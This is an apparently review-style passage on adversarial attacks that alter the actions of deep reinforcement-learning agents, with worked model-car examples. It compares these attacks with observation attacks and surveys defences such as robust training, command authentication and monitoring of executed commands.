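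3. After the episode, it updates its estimate of the return that follows from that angle.
4. Once it has tried a half often enough, it divides that half in two and searches the parts in the same way.

The attacker judges each part by a lower confidence bound, which is the part's estimated return minus an allowance for uncertainty. The allowance covers chance, the width of the part, and the attacker's grouping of similar states. A rarely tried part gets a large allowance and therefore a low bound, so the attacker tries it again. As evidence builds, the search narrows to the angles that really are bad.

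Luo and colleagues compared LCBT with an attacker who knows the environment completely and so knows the worst action from the start. In a task where the victim moved a slider along a rail, policies trained with DDPG and PPO gave commands in the target range more than 98 per cent of the time after either attack. In a second task, with a vehicle on a flat surface, TD3 policies also exceeded 98 per cent, while DDPG policies reached 71 to 73 per cent under LCBT and 77 to 84 per cent under the informed attacker. Knowing the environment in advance therefore gave the attacker an advantage of about 7 to 11 percentage points against DDPG on the vehicle, but made a difference of little more than 1 point in the other cases.

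The tasks are very small, though, with ten steps per episode. For the vehicle, LCBT divided a two-dimensional space of positions into 81 cells, enough for nine along each side. Nine divisions along each of five dimensions would require 59,049 cells, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions. LCBT also requires the reward, which the attacker can see during training but may not see once the victim is in use.

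### Attackers who eavesdrop

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2020), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers who have neither the victim's weights nor a copy of its environment. The weakest attacker sees only the game screens. Others can also see the victim's commands, its rewards or both. These attackers alter the victim's observations, but an action attacker could learn about a victim in the same way.

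The substitute model an attacker can train depends on what data it can see. If it sees only screens, it can train a network to predict the next screen. If it also sees rewards, it can train one to estimate the return from each screen. If it sees the victim's commands, it can train one to predict what the victim will do. The attacker then uses its substitute to compute false observations and shows them to the victim.

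Inkawhich and colleagues tested this on DQN and PPO agents in four Atari games. The imitators produced the strongest attacks, about as strong as those from a substitute agent trained in the game, so overhearing commands helped the attacker nearly as much as unlimited access to the environment. Attacks from the other two models were generally weaker, but even those from the screen predictor lowered the victims' scores.

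Small random noise on the screen, which requires no knowledge of the agent, also significantly lowered the scores of ordinary agents. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore attacked agents that had trained with such noise. Otherwise, they couldn't have told whether a successful attack depended on what the attacker had learned.

An action attacker could combine an imitator with a model that predicts the next screen from the current screen and a command, then train on these copies of the victim and its environment. Inkawhich and colleagues used similar parts only to choose when to attack. Their attacker predicted the screen that would follow each possible command, estimated the return from each, and attacked when the estimates differed widely. This worked much better than attacking at random times but worse than using a substitute agent trained in the game. They attribute the shortfall to unreliable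 return estimates.

A model of the environment learned from recordings may be least reliable for the actions an attacker most needs to substitute. Recordings of a good driver contain few examples of steering hard left on a straight road, so a model trained on them may predict the result badly. The attacker could change a few commands and watch what happens, but that goes beyond eavesdropping and might reveal the attacker.

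In other respects, a substitute should be more useful for attacking actions than for attacking observations. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons why false observations computed on a substitute often fail against the real victim: they don't match how the victim makes decisions, and they are fitted too closely to the substitute. A false observation works only if the victim makes the intended mistake, whereas adding one unit of steering turns the wheels by the same extra amount whichever victim gave the command. A poor substitute can still lead the attacker to mispredict how the victim will respond at later steps.

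### Do action attacks need white-box access?

According to Jiang and colleagues, most action attacks rely on "white-box access to the policy network or its gradients", and the attacker must also be able to alter the victim's commands. The second requirement applies to every action attack by definition. The first applies to the myopic and look-ahead attacks, which need the network to compute their changes, but not to Lee and colleagues' trained attackers, which need a copy of the victim but not its weights. LCBT and Liu and Lai's attack need neither a copy nor the weights.

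Jiang and colleagues don't mention any of these three methods when they discuss action attacks. For attacks that use gradients to change actions within a budget, they cite a paper that, judging by its title, is about inserting nodes into graphs to mislead graph neural networks.

Some papers use "white-box" to mean that the attacker knows the victim, and others to mean that it knows the environment. Luo and colleagues' white-box attacker knows everything about the environment, but their attack doesn't use the victim's network. In Liu and Lai's definition, a white-box attacker may know the environment, the victim's algorithm, the victim's earlier policies, or all of these. Luo and colleagues also list one method that requires knowledge of the victim's model or algorithm but not of the environment, and another, for several agents learning together, that requires knowledge of the environment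 but not of the victims' models or algorithms.

Authors also disagree about how to classify individual attacks. In their text, Luo and colleagues include Lee and colleagues' trained attackers among methods that need prior knowledge of the environment or the victim, but in their comparison table they mark them as needing neither. Both descriptions are defensible, since the attacker needs a copy of the environment and of the victim but doesn't have to know how either works. Wu and colleagues' survey contains a clearer mistake. It lists the myopic and look-ahead attacks as black-box attacks on agents in training, but Lee and colleagues describe them as white-box attacks and used them on agents that had finished training.

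Black-box access doesn't separate action attacks from observation attacks either. *SEBA* (2025) computes false images for a victim using only the states, actions and rewards that an outsider can record. Jiang and colleagues present their rival agent as a black-box attack because it uses no weights or gradients. But in their wrestling example, the attacker's reward function may query the victim's policy for its response to a slightly different observation. In that case, the attacker needs a victim it can query freely during training, much like the working copy that Lee and colleagues assume.

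## Damage from the two kinds of attack, measured side by side

Researchers compare the two attacks by setting the same limit on how much each can change and measuring how much reward the agent loses. But a 10 per cent change to a sensor reading is not equivalent to a 10 per cent change to a motor command. Researchers therefore have to choose what counts as the same limit, and their choice can determine which attack appears more harmful.

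In the model car, the position sensor covers the 2-metre width of the lane, and steering commands range from −2 to +2. With a budget of 10 per cent of each range, an observation attacker can shift the position reading by 0.2 metres, which leaves the car 0.2 metres off centre. An action attacker can add 0.4 units to every command, which leaves the car 0.08 metres off centre. The observation attack looks two and a half times as harmful. But if the sensor covers 10 metres of road, 10 per cent of its range is 1 metre, enough to push the car to the edge of the lane. The observation attack then looks more than twelve times as harmful, although the car's policy and steering have not changed.

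### Fairer ways to set the budget

A defender deciding whether to protect the camera or the command channel first would want to know how much money, time and skill each attack takes. Researchers have mostly limited attacks by the size of the change, which is much easier to measure.

Another option is to give both attackers the same chance of detection. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, argue that a small change isn't necessarily hard to detect, because detection depends on what the victim checks and on how the environment behaves. They measure the detectability of an action attack by its information rate:

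I = average of KL( P̃(· | s, a), P(· | s, a) )

P is the normal transition rule and P̃ is the rule under attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is 0 when the two rules give the same probabilities and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The average is over the states and commands that occur during the attack. If the victim accepts one false alarm every T steps on average, and T is large, the best detector takes about ln(T) / I steps to notice the attack.

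Suppose wind gusts randomly vary the car's sideways movement, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per step. Adding one unit of steering shifts the average movement by 0.2 metres, which gives an information rate of 0.5. If the detector is allowed one false alarm every 10,000 steps, it takes about 18 steps to detect the attack. In calmer weather, with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres, the rate is 50 and one altered step is enough for detection. Russo and Proutiere's measure covers only action attacks, so comparing the two kinds would require an equivalent measure for observation attacks.

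Researchers could also compare how far each attack moves the executed action from the command the policy would have given without an attack. This measure works for both kinds because observation attacks also change the action. For an observation attack, however, it captures only the effect, not what the attacker had to do to the sensor.

### Five algorithms on five simulated robots

Few studies test both attacks. In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) compared the two on agents trained with PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC (soft actor-critic), which rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. The agents controlled five simulated MuJoCo robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Swimmer. They ran each experiment with six random seeds and 100 episodes per seed, and measured the percentage change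 in the return.

Most of Liu and colleagues' attacks were simple black-box rules that added a positive or negative amount to the numbers in the observation or the command. The size of the change was random, a share of the number's possible range, or a share of its current value. Its direction matched the sign of the original number, opposed it, or was random, and a random direction was either the same for all the numbers or different for each. They tested budgets of 25, 50, 100 and 200 per cent, then repeated the tests in steps of 5 percentage points.

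At budgets of 25 and 50 per cent, changing observations did at least as much harm as changing actions, and more in Hopper, Swimmer and Walker. Above 50 per cent, changing actions did more harm. In HalfCheetah, the largest drop from observation attacks came within the first 10 per cent of the budget, and losses then levelled off. Action attacks had little effect below 5 per cent, but their damage grew with the budget and, averaged over all the tasks, was still growing at 200 per cent. Ant accounts for much of this growth. Without it, losses from action attacks rose more slowly, though still faster than those from observation attacks.

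Changes with the opposite sign to the original command generally did the most harm, and changes with the same sign did the least, because an opposing change can cancel or reverse the command. If the budget is a percentage of the command's value, a car that should steer +1 goes straight after an opposing change of 100 per cent and steers −1 after one of 200 per cent. A same-sign change of 100 per cent turns +1 into +2, which has no effect if the car is already steering as far as it can.

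In Ant, this pattern partly reversed. Opposing changes to the commands raised most agents' returns, while same-sign changes were among the most harmful. Liu and colleagues suspect that the algorithms hadn't found the best policies for this task, and that Ant's movement in three dimensions makes the effects of its commands more complex. The reward may also play a part, because the standard version of Ant penalizes large commands more heavily than the other robots' tasks do. A moderate opposing change makes a command smaller and reduces this penalty, while a same-sign change increases it. Ant is also an awkward test of observation attacks that change each reading by a percentage, because most of its readings are zero and stay zero.

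Liu and colleagues also ran three white-box attacks. Two altered observations, one using the fast gradient sign method and the other projected gradient descent. The third, the myopic attack, altered actions. With large budgets, all three did similar damage. With small budgets, the effect of the myopic attack varied more between algorithms.

SAC's result was the most surprising. SAC and TD3 had withstood the simple changes best, but even a small budget for the myopic attack greatly reduced SAC's return, whether or not Ant is included. It is not unusual for an agent to tolerate simple changes and fail under well-chosen ones, as Nie and colleagues' TD3 agent did in Walker2d, but Liu and colleagues don't know why SAC was so much more sensitive to this attack than the other algorithms. One possibility is that SAC tries a wider range of actions in training, so its critic learns more accurate values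 for bad actions, which helps the attacker choose harmful ones. Attacking the SAC agents with another agent's critic would help to test this.

TD3's ranking is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues call it the most robust algorithm across black-box and white-box attacks, but it was one of the two most sensitive to white-box attacks on observations. Their robustness score is an average, so gains offset losses. Small myopic attacks appear to have raised TD3's average return by almost 100 per cent, but this effect disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out the Ant task. TD3's high score may therefore be partly due to an attack that raised its return in that task.

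As the attack budget increased, the agent's return fell much more steeply under the white-box attacks than under the simple ones, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The budgets for the simple attacks are percentages, while those for the white-box attacks are taken from earlier papers and use a different scale. The white-box attacks also search for a harmful change, whereas the simple ones follow a fixed rule. The steeper fall could come from larger changes, better-chosen ones, or both.

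### A possible explanation for the curves

The curves may differ because the two attacks cause harm in different ways, though this is an interpretation that Liu and colleagues didn't test. A small false reading can make the policy choose a very different action, so even small observation attacks do damage. Once the readings are badly wrong, the policy already performs poorly and further errors add little. The policy corrects small errors in its commands, so action attacks do severe damage only when they exceed the largest correction it can make.

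The model car shows the second half of this pattern, but its policy is smooth, so it doesn't show the early damage from observation attacks. The table assumes that the sensor's range is the width of the lane and that the attacker always pushes in the same direction.

| Budget, as a share of the range | Sensor reading shifted | Steering changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 m off centre | 0.08 m off centre |
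| 25% | 0.5 m off centre | 0.2 m off centre |
| 50% | 1 m off centre, at the edge of the lane | 0.4 m off centre |
| 60% | Leaves the lane | Leaves the lane |

The steering attack pushes the car out of its lane only when its budget exceeds 50 per cent, or 2 units, because the car can steer back by at most 2 units. For any motor with the same range in both directions, this limit is half the total range. Liu and colleagues' action attacks also began to do more damage than the observation attacks at around 50 per cent, but this may be a coincidence, because many of their attacks didn't push steadily in one direction and some of their budgets were shares of the command's current value.

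The point where the curves cross depends on how budgets are defined. If Liu and colleagues had assumed sensor ranges half as wide, each observation budget would have allowed half the change, and the action attacks would probably have started doing more damage than the observation attacks at a lower percentage. The shapes of the curves are better evidence, because rescaling the budget stretches a curve horizontally, but a curve that levels off will still do so at a high enough budget.

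Russo and Proutiere's limit on the damage from an action attack also fits this explanation:

largest loss of expected return ≤ 2γR / (1 − γ)² · D

R is the largest possible reward, and D is the largest difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a change of action can make to the probabilities of the next state. The policy doesn't appear in this formula, whereas the earlier limit for observation attacks depends on how strongly the policy reacts to false readings. The new limit allows for the worst case and ignores any correction by the policy, so a good policy may lose far less.

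### Pushes, false readings and policies that can't recover

If correction explains the curves, action attacks should do more harm when the victim can't recover from an error. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence for this. In its experiments, agents balancing a pole on a moving cart generally coped better with disturbances to their actions than to their observations. With PPO, the return stayed close to normal under a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons on the cart.

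The exception was a disturbance lasting only two steps, where even very large false readings had little effect but a large push on the cart made the agents lose control of the pole. The false readings end before the agent has moved the cart far, whereas a strong push may tip the pole too far for any later command to bring it back upright. Glossop and colleagues measured the pushes in newtons and the false readings in units such as metres and radians, so their sizes aren't comparable.

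A policy may also fail to recover because it never learned how. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, usually learn from recorded demonstrations instead of by trial and error. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested several of these models with noise set as a percentage of each channel's maximum value, and found them most vulnerable to noise in their actions. One model, π₀, succeeded in only 52.4 per cent of attempts with 2.5 per cent action noise and failed completely at 5 per cent.

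Their explanation is that one wrong movement can take the robot into a situation the recordings don't cover, where its next movement is likely to be wrong too. In theory, such errors can grow with the square of the task's length, but they grow only in proportion to the length for an agent that learned by interacting with its environment and so can partly correct its errors.

This fits the idea that correction protects Liu and colleagues' agents from small action errors, but there are other explanations. Slight noise in a camera image may do less harm than a false joint angle. Precise movements also need small commands, so noise of 5 per cent of the maximum could be as large as the command itself.

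Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, found the opposite ranking in seven vision-language-action models. On average, the models kept 60.8 per cent of their normal success rate with disturbed actions, 55.4 per cent with disturbed images and 54.0 per cent with disturbed readings of the robot's own position. But each kind of disturbance had its own scale. The strongest settings included covering 40 per cent of the image and delaying commands by five steps, and there is no reason to treat these as equally severe.

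The average for actions also combines very different results. The models kept 47.7 per cent of their normal success rate when commands arrived late and 70.2 per cent when some commands were lost, so the average implies about 65 per cent for random noise. Each of these three figures is itself an average over three strengths, so the noise figure could include a collapse like π₀'s. Models that worked normally at the two weaker noise levels and failed completely at the strongest would keep 67 per cent.

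Both studies of vision-language-action models mostly used random disturbances, so they provide little evidence of how the models would perform against an attacker who picks the most damaging change.

### One attacker with both kinds of access

An attacker who can change both observations and actions has to decide how to divide the budget between them. In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) studied this in teams of simulated predators that chase prey. Their attacker uses gradients to find a harmful change to the observations, then a harmful change to the resulting actions. For one team of three predators, they tested total budgets from 0.02 to 0.10 and divided each in 11 ways.

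Changing each number in the predators' observations by up to 0.04 did about as much harm as changing each number in their commands by up to 0.08. Guo, Liu and Zhou conclude that the predators are more sensitive to changes in their observations. But each predator's observation contains 16 numbers and its command only two. If the attacker uses the full limit on every number, the observation change has an ℓ₂ norm of 0.16 and the command change one of 0.11. The observation change is the larger one by this measure, so whether the predators are more sensitive to observation changes depends on the norm.

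The gradient method also worked better on actions than on observations. In all 12 tests on teams without special defences, the gradient attack on observations did less harm than random noise with the same limit, while the gradient attack on actions did more harm than random noise in 11 of the 12. Many of these differences were small, and a better method might find much more harmful observation changes.

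*SAJA* also reports how far each attack moved the executed actions from the original commands. Among the four attacks that altered observations, those that typically moved the actions further also reduced the team's return more. This supports comparing the two kinds of attack by how much they change the executed action, although that measure ignores the direction of the change, which made a large difference in Liu and colleagues' tests.

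An attack can make agents less safe without lowering their return. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) altered the observations of teams that had learned to stay within safety limits. When they attacked three of the six agents in one team on a simulated hand-manipulation task, the team's safety cost, a score for unsafe behaviour, rose from 0 to 21.4, while its reward rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6. They tested only observation attacks, so their results don't show which kind of attack is worse. Liu and colleagues measured only the return, so their curves could miss such harm from either kind.

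## Defences: robust training and checking the executed command

A defender can train the policy to limit the damage when its commands are altered before they are executed. A defender can also work outside the policy, and try to prevent the alteration or check the commands and raise an alarm if they have changed. Reinforcement-learning researchers have worked mostly on training, and much of that work builds on the two models that Tessler and colleagues published in 2019.

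### Two games between agent and adversary

Tessler and colleagues treat the problem as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary loses whatever the agent gains. In each state, the agent picks an action a and the adversary picks an action b from the same set. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's power. The two games combine the actions differently:

- Probabilistic: ã = a with probability 1 − α, and ã = b with probability α
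- Noisy: ã = (1 − α)a + αb

Suppose α is 0.1, the agent steers +2 and the adversary steers −2. In the probabilistic game, the wheels turn to +2 nine times out of ten and to −2 otherwise. In the noisy game, they turn to 1.6 every time. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic game to a sudden push and the noisy game to a constant extra load. The noisy game works only with continuous commands, because it produces in-between values such as 1.6.

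In both games, the agent looks for the policy that earns the highest return against the most harmful adversary.

### When a random policy helps

Tessler and colleagues use a reward equal to the square of the executed action to show that the best policy in the noisy game may be random. The same reward could apply to a car heading for an obstacle in the middle of the road, where the car can steer anywhere from −1 to 1 and pass on either side.

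Suppose α is 0.2. If the agent always steers +1, the adversary picks −1, the wheels turn to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the reward is 0.36. No other fixed choice does better. The agent can instead toss a coin to choose between +1 and −1. The adversary knows the policy but not how the coin will land, so any push that weakens one turn strengthens the other. If the adversary plays b, the average reward is 0.64 + 0.04b², which is lowest at b = 0, where the agent gets 0.64.

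In the probabilistic game, the average reward is 0.8a² + 0.2b². Whatever the other player does, the adversary should pick 0 and the agent should pick +1 or −1. The agent then earns 0.8 with either action, so choosing between them at random gains nothing.

The same separation holds in every probabilistic game:

V(s) = (1 − α) · max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ] + α · min over b of [ R(s, b) + γ E V(s′) ]

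The agent's choice appears only in the part with the maximum, and some single action always achieves that maximum, so an optimal deterministic policy always exists. In each state, the agent picks the best action for the case in which it keeps control. V accounts for the danger of losing control later. If a road runs along a cliff for ten steps and one wrong step is fatal, an adversary with α = 0.1 takes control at least once with a probability of 65 per cent. The road therefore has a low value, and the agent avoids it.

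Randomness helps in the noisy game only because the adversary chooses without seeing the command. Most attackers in earlier sections see the command before choosing. Such an attacker would respond to +1 with −1 and to −1 with +1, so the coin-tossing agent would earn 0.36, the same as with a fixed choice. This agrees with McMahan and colleagues' calculation, in which a victim never needs to randomise if its attacker sees each command.

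### Planning for the worst model in a set

Engineers often don't know exactly how a machine will respond to commands. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner has a set of possible models, each consisting of transition rules and a reward function, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return across them.

The probabilistic game is a special case of this. Suppose the adversary follows a fixed rule that picks b(s) in state s. The agent then faces the transition rule

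P̃(s′ | s, a) = (1 − α) · P(s′ | s, a) + α · P(s′ | s, b(s))

and its expected reward is a mixture of the same kind. Each rule the adversary might follow produces one model, and all its possible rules together produce a set. Playing well against the worst adversary is the same as planning for the worst model in this set. The adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others, so a planner can work out the worst case state by state.

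The designer only has to choose α, whereas other robust methods need a list of models or a range for each uncertain quantity, such as mass and friction. But Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't handle every kind of disturbance, since it covers only effects that the agent's own actions could produce.

### Results in MuJoCo

For small problems, Tessler and colleagues solve the probabilistic game by repeating two steps. They find the agent's best policy against the current adversary, then move the adversary's policy towards the most harmful response. The values provably converge to those of the optimal policies. The proof doesn't cover the noisy game, where improving the adversary means solving a small game in every state.

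The version for robots adapts DDPG. One network is the agent's policy, another is the adversary's, and a critic estimates the return from the two combined. Because this version uses neural networks, it is not guaranteed to converge. In the noisy game, it also searches only deterministic policies, although the best policy may be random.

They tuned both versions on Hopper, with five random seeds per setting and values of α from 0.01 to 0.2. The probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version showed no clear pattern, and slight changes to its settings could change its performance radically. They then used α = 0.1 for both versions in other MuJoCo tasks. To test the policies, they replaced commands with random ones at various rates and changed the robots' masses. In most tasks, both versions outperformed ordinary DDPG, even without disturbance. The probabilistic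 version did worse than ordinary training in InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task.

The gain without disturbances may come partly from exploration. An adversary forces the agent into situations it wouldn't otherwise try, and in Hopper the probabilistic version beat ordinary DDPG even without the random noise that DDPG normally adds for exploration. When the agent gathered its experience without interference but still trained for the worst case, the probabilistic version lost its advantage, while the noisy version kept most of it. The noisy version's gain may therefore come from the training objective itself.

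Later measurements cast doubt on the gain. Nie and colleagues trained both versions and reported the better score in each test. Without an attack, the returns were lower than those of ordinary TD3 by 9 per cent in Hopper, 34 per cent in Walker2d, 85 per cent in HalfCheetah and 87 per cent in Ant. Part of the gap may be due to the underlying algorithm, since TD3 is an improved form of DDPG, but the robust training itself may also lower returns when there is no attack.

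### Training on gradient attacks

Tessler and colleagues' adversary is a network that learns alongside the agent. In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (2020), Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues instead used the myopic attack, which they calculated from the agent's own policy. At every training step, they altered the PPO agent's command, executed the altered command and let the agent learn from the result. They repeated the attack's gradient steps until the command stopped changing, to make each attack as strong as the method allowed.

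The task was Lunar Lander, with a budget of 1 per step. Seven agents trained for 15,000 episodes with the ℓ₁ norm and seven with the ℓ₂ norm. A score above 2.5 means the craft landed and switched off its engines. Between 1 and 2.5, it landed but left them running, and below 1 it crashed or flew out of the frame.

| Norm | Training | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | Ordinary | 2.21 ± 0.74 | 0.74 ± 1.33 |
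| ℓ₁ | With attacks | 2.21 ± 0.54 | 2.39 ± 0.47 |
| ℓ₂ | Ordinary | 2.21 ± 0.74 | 0.60 ± 1.10 |
| ℓ₂ | With attacks | 1.74 ± 0.63 | 2.00 ± 0.61 |

Training with attacks removed the damage. It did not reduce normal performance with the ℓ₁ norm, but reduced it by 21 per cent with the ℓ₂ norm. Tan and colleagues think ℓ₂ attacks are harder to train against because they spread the change over both thrusters. They also conclude that the training sometimes improved performance without an attack, but their averages don't show this. The score of 2.39 is higher than the ordinary agent's 2.21, but it comes from a test under attack.

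Both groups of specially trained agents did better under attack than without one. They had faced the attack at every step of training, so normal conditions were unfamiliar to them. They may have adapted to that particular attack instead of becoming robust in general. Tan and colleagues left tests against other attacks to future work.

### Adjusting the adversary's strength

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) first trained agents in the noisy game with the adversary's strength, α, held fixed. Returns in Hopper and HalfCheetah fell sharply with α = 0.2 but stayed close to normal with α = 0.01. However, the stronger adversary made most policies more tolerant of changes in the robot's mass.

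Their method, A2P, therefore adjusts the strength, here called ε, during training. It starts at 0.1 and depends on d, the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's. By their formula, ε rises when d is smaller than its recent average and falls when d is larger. The change to the executed action has size ε · d, so this rule keeps the disturbance fairly steady. (Their explanation describes the opposite, a weaker attack when the two actions are close.)

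Liu and colleagues combined A2P with SAC and trained it on four MuJoCo tasks with five random seeds each. In most tasks, its returns during training stayed close to those of ordinary SAC, while training with a fixed strength lowered returns. They tested the policies in 121 combinations of mass and friction per task, and A2P did best overall in all four.

However, one test makes it less certain that the adaptive adversary is responsible. The setting β controls how slowly the average of d changes. At β = 1, the average stays at its starting value of 0, so by the formula ε can only fall, and training should eventually turn into ordinary SAC. In Hopper, agents trained with this setting scored 2972 without an attack and 2566 under an attack on observations. With the best setting, β = 0.5, they scored 3043 and 2621. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which range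 from about 480 to 810.

They also didn't attack the agents' actions after training. Their results support A2P for coping with an imperfect simulator, but don't show whether it helps against an attacker who alters actions.

### Training against the worst-case attack

Nie and colleagues use their critic for the worst-case attack, Q_adv, to train the victim as well as to attack it. It works alongside an ordinary critic Q, and the policy learns to maximise

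ω · Q(s, a) + (1 − ω) · Q_adv(s, a + δ)

where a is the policy's command and δ is the change that minimises Q_adv. The weight ω, between 0.4 and 0.6, balances normal performance against robustness. When the two critics pull a TD3 policy in conflicting directions, the method removes the conflicting part of each gradient. It has no separate adversary network, so it needs no extra trial runs to train one.

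The table gives average returns without an attack and under the worst-case attack, separated by a slash. "Random noise" means ordinary TD3 trained with random changes to its commands.

| Task | Ordinary TD3 | Random noise | Tessler and colleagues' games | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 5330 / 2130 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 3830 / 1064 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
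| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2887 / 778 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 11167 / 2902 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

In all of these tasks, returns without an attack were 12 to 24 per cent higher with worst-case training than with ordinary TD3. Some of this gain may come from tuning, because Nie and colleagues adjusted ω and the attack size for each task. The gain might also shrink with longer training, since all the methods trained for a fixed number of steps and their method learned faster. Worst-case training also took more computing time (5.4 hours instead of 1.9 in Walker2d).

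The protection is limited. Under the worst-case attack, the specially trained agents still lost 54 per cent of their return in Ant and about three quarters in the other tasks. In HalfCheetah, they lost a slightly larger share than ordinary TD3 agents did, and scored higher under attack only because their return without an attack was higher. Training with random noise, a much simpler method, achieved between half and three quarters of the improvement under attack in the three tasks other than HalfCheetah.

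The best result came from PPO in Hopper, where worst-case training raised the return under attack from 1473 to 2575. Under attack, these agents lost 25 per cent of their normal return, compared with 54 per cent for ordinary PPO agents. The test was fairly demanding because Nie and colleagues trained a new attack critic against each finished policy.

### Fine-tuning a trained victim

In their 2020 study, Lee and colleagues tried to protect victims from an attacker trained to steer them to its own goal. They compared three schemes:

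- The victim and the attacker both start untrained and learn together.
- An untrained victim learns while a trained attacker interferes.
- A trained victim continues its training while a trained attacker interferes.

Only the last scheme worked. When both sides learn together, each faces an opponent that keeps changing, and training may never converge. Lee and colleagues suspect that an untrained victim facing a strong attacker has almost nothing but failures to learn from. They suggest starting with weak attacks and gradually strengthening them.

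The schemes were applied only to victims that were already vulnerable. The table shows how many times per episode the victim reached each goal before and after fine-tuning. The two goals were at least 0.5 apart.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal, under attack | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| Victim's own goal, under attack | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Victim's own goal, no attack | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The attacker's success fell by almost half, and the victim lost 18 per cent of its normal performance. Results varied widely. The attacker's average of 6.0 had a standard deviation of 4.9, and Lee and colleagues report that success depended heavily on the random seed.

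The improvement may not hold against a new attacker. Lee and colleagues expected an attacker to work poorly after its victim had been significantly retrained. If they tested the fine-tuned victims against the old attacker, part of the drop from 10.8 to 6.0 may have occurred only because that attacker was out of date. Training a new attacker against the fine-tuned victims would show how much of the protection remains.

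### Extreme commands and smooth policies

Lee and colleagues intended the training to make victims command extreme values more often, because they had found that victims whose commands were often exactly −1 or +1 were harder to steer. One explanation, covered earlier, is that the attacker learns less from such commands. Another is that the attacker can do less to change the resulting action. If the command is already +1, pushing it higher has no effect. Pushing it down by 0.5 only weakens the turn, whereas the same push reverses a command of +0.2.

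The model car's usual policy steers back towards the middle in proportion to the car's distance from it. Suppose another policy always steers back at the full 2 units unless the car is exactly in the middle. When an attacker adds +1 to every command, the car stays 0.2 metres off centre under the usual policy but alternates between 0.2 metres and 0 under the full-force policy, which halves the average error. Under either policy, the car still leaves the lane when the attacker adds +3.

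Lee and colleagues contrast their result with Russo and Proutiere's suggestion that smooth policies resist observation attacks better. The two findings concern different attacks, so both can be true, but they support opposite design choices. If an attacker shifts the car's position reading by 1 centimetre, the usual policy ends up 1 centimetre off centre. The full-force policy responds by steering +2, which moves the car 0.4 metres. It then steers back, reads the false position again and repeats the swing.

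The evidence that extreme commands make a policy robust is a correlation across victims in one simulated task. Lee and colleagues didn't train policies that differed only in how often they issued such commands, so some other trait of these victims may have made them robust.

Extreme commands also cause mechanical wear. Engineers call a controller that switches between its limits "bang-bang", and Lee and colleagues warn that it shortens the life of mechanical parts through friction and fatigue. A steering motor would wear this way in everyday use, even if no one ever attacked it.

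### Protecting the command channel

Robust training doesn't prevent an attacker from altering commands on their way to the motor. One way to secure this channel is to authenticate the commands. The agent's computer and the steering motor's controller share a secret key. The computer uses the key to calculate a short code from each command and sends the two together. The controller repeats the calculation and rejects any command whose code doesn't match. A serial number in each message lets the controller reject a genuine "full left" that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

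Authenticating commands prevents an attacker on the connection from changing 0 to +1, but the attacker can still block or delay messages. A time limit lets the controller reject late commands, but it must then act without a valid one. It could hold the last steering angle, which is wrong at the start of a bend, or go straight, which is wrong in the middle of one. Authentication also fails if the attacker has the key or changes the command before the computer calculates the authentication code. It doesn't help against someone who has weakened the motor either, because the command arrives intact.

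Authentication alone doesn't hide the commands. Encrypting them as well would keep an eavesdropper from getting the information that Lee and colleagues' trained attackers relied on.

### Comparing the command with what happens

A sensor on a vehicle's steering column can measure the executed action, and a monitor can compare it with the agent's command. This check detects a forged command, a delay or a weak motor, because each changes the executed action. It doesn't distinguish an attack from a fault, but the operator needs to know about either.

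Real motors lag and sensors are noisy, so the monitor has to tolerate small differences between the command and the sensor reading. If it ignores differences of up to 1 unit, an attacker can add 1 unit to every command indefinitely. Adding up the differences over time would reveal this constant push, but the alarm would come later. The attacker might also falsify the sensor reading so that it matches the command.

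In their review, Tan and colleagues cite control-engineering research that found attacks on actuators may also go undetected if they change faster than the sensors take readings. For example, an attacker could jerk the wheels to the right and turn them back before the next reading. According to the same review, controllers that work at several different rates can reduce this problem.

A monitor without a sensor on the actuator can instead use a model to predict where the command should take the car, then compare the prediction with the next observation. If the steering command was 0 in the middle of the lane but the car is now 0.2 metres to the right, something turned the wheels or pushed the car. This check can detect disturbances that a steering sensor would miss, but it needs a good model and doesn't distinguish attacks from wind or potholes. It fails if the attacker can also falsify observations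 to match the prediction.

Detection may come too late. By Russo and Proutiere's formula, the best detector in the earlier windy example needs about three steps to detect a push of +3. By then, the car is on average 0.8 metres to the right, with 0.2 metres of lane left. If a parked car stands 0.3 metres from the middle, the car has already hit it.

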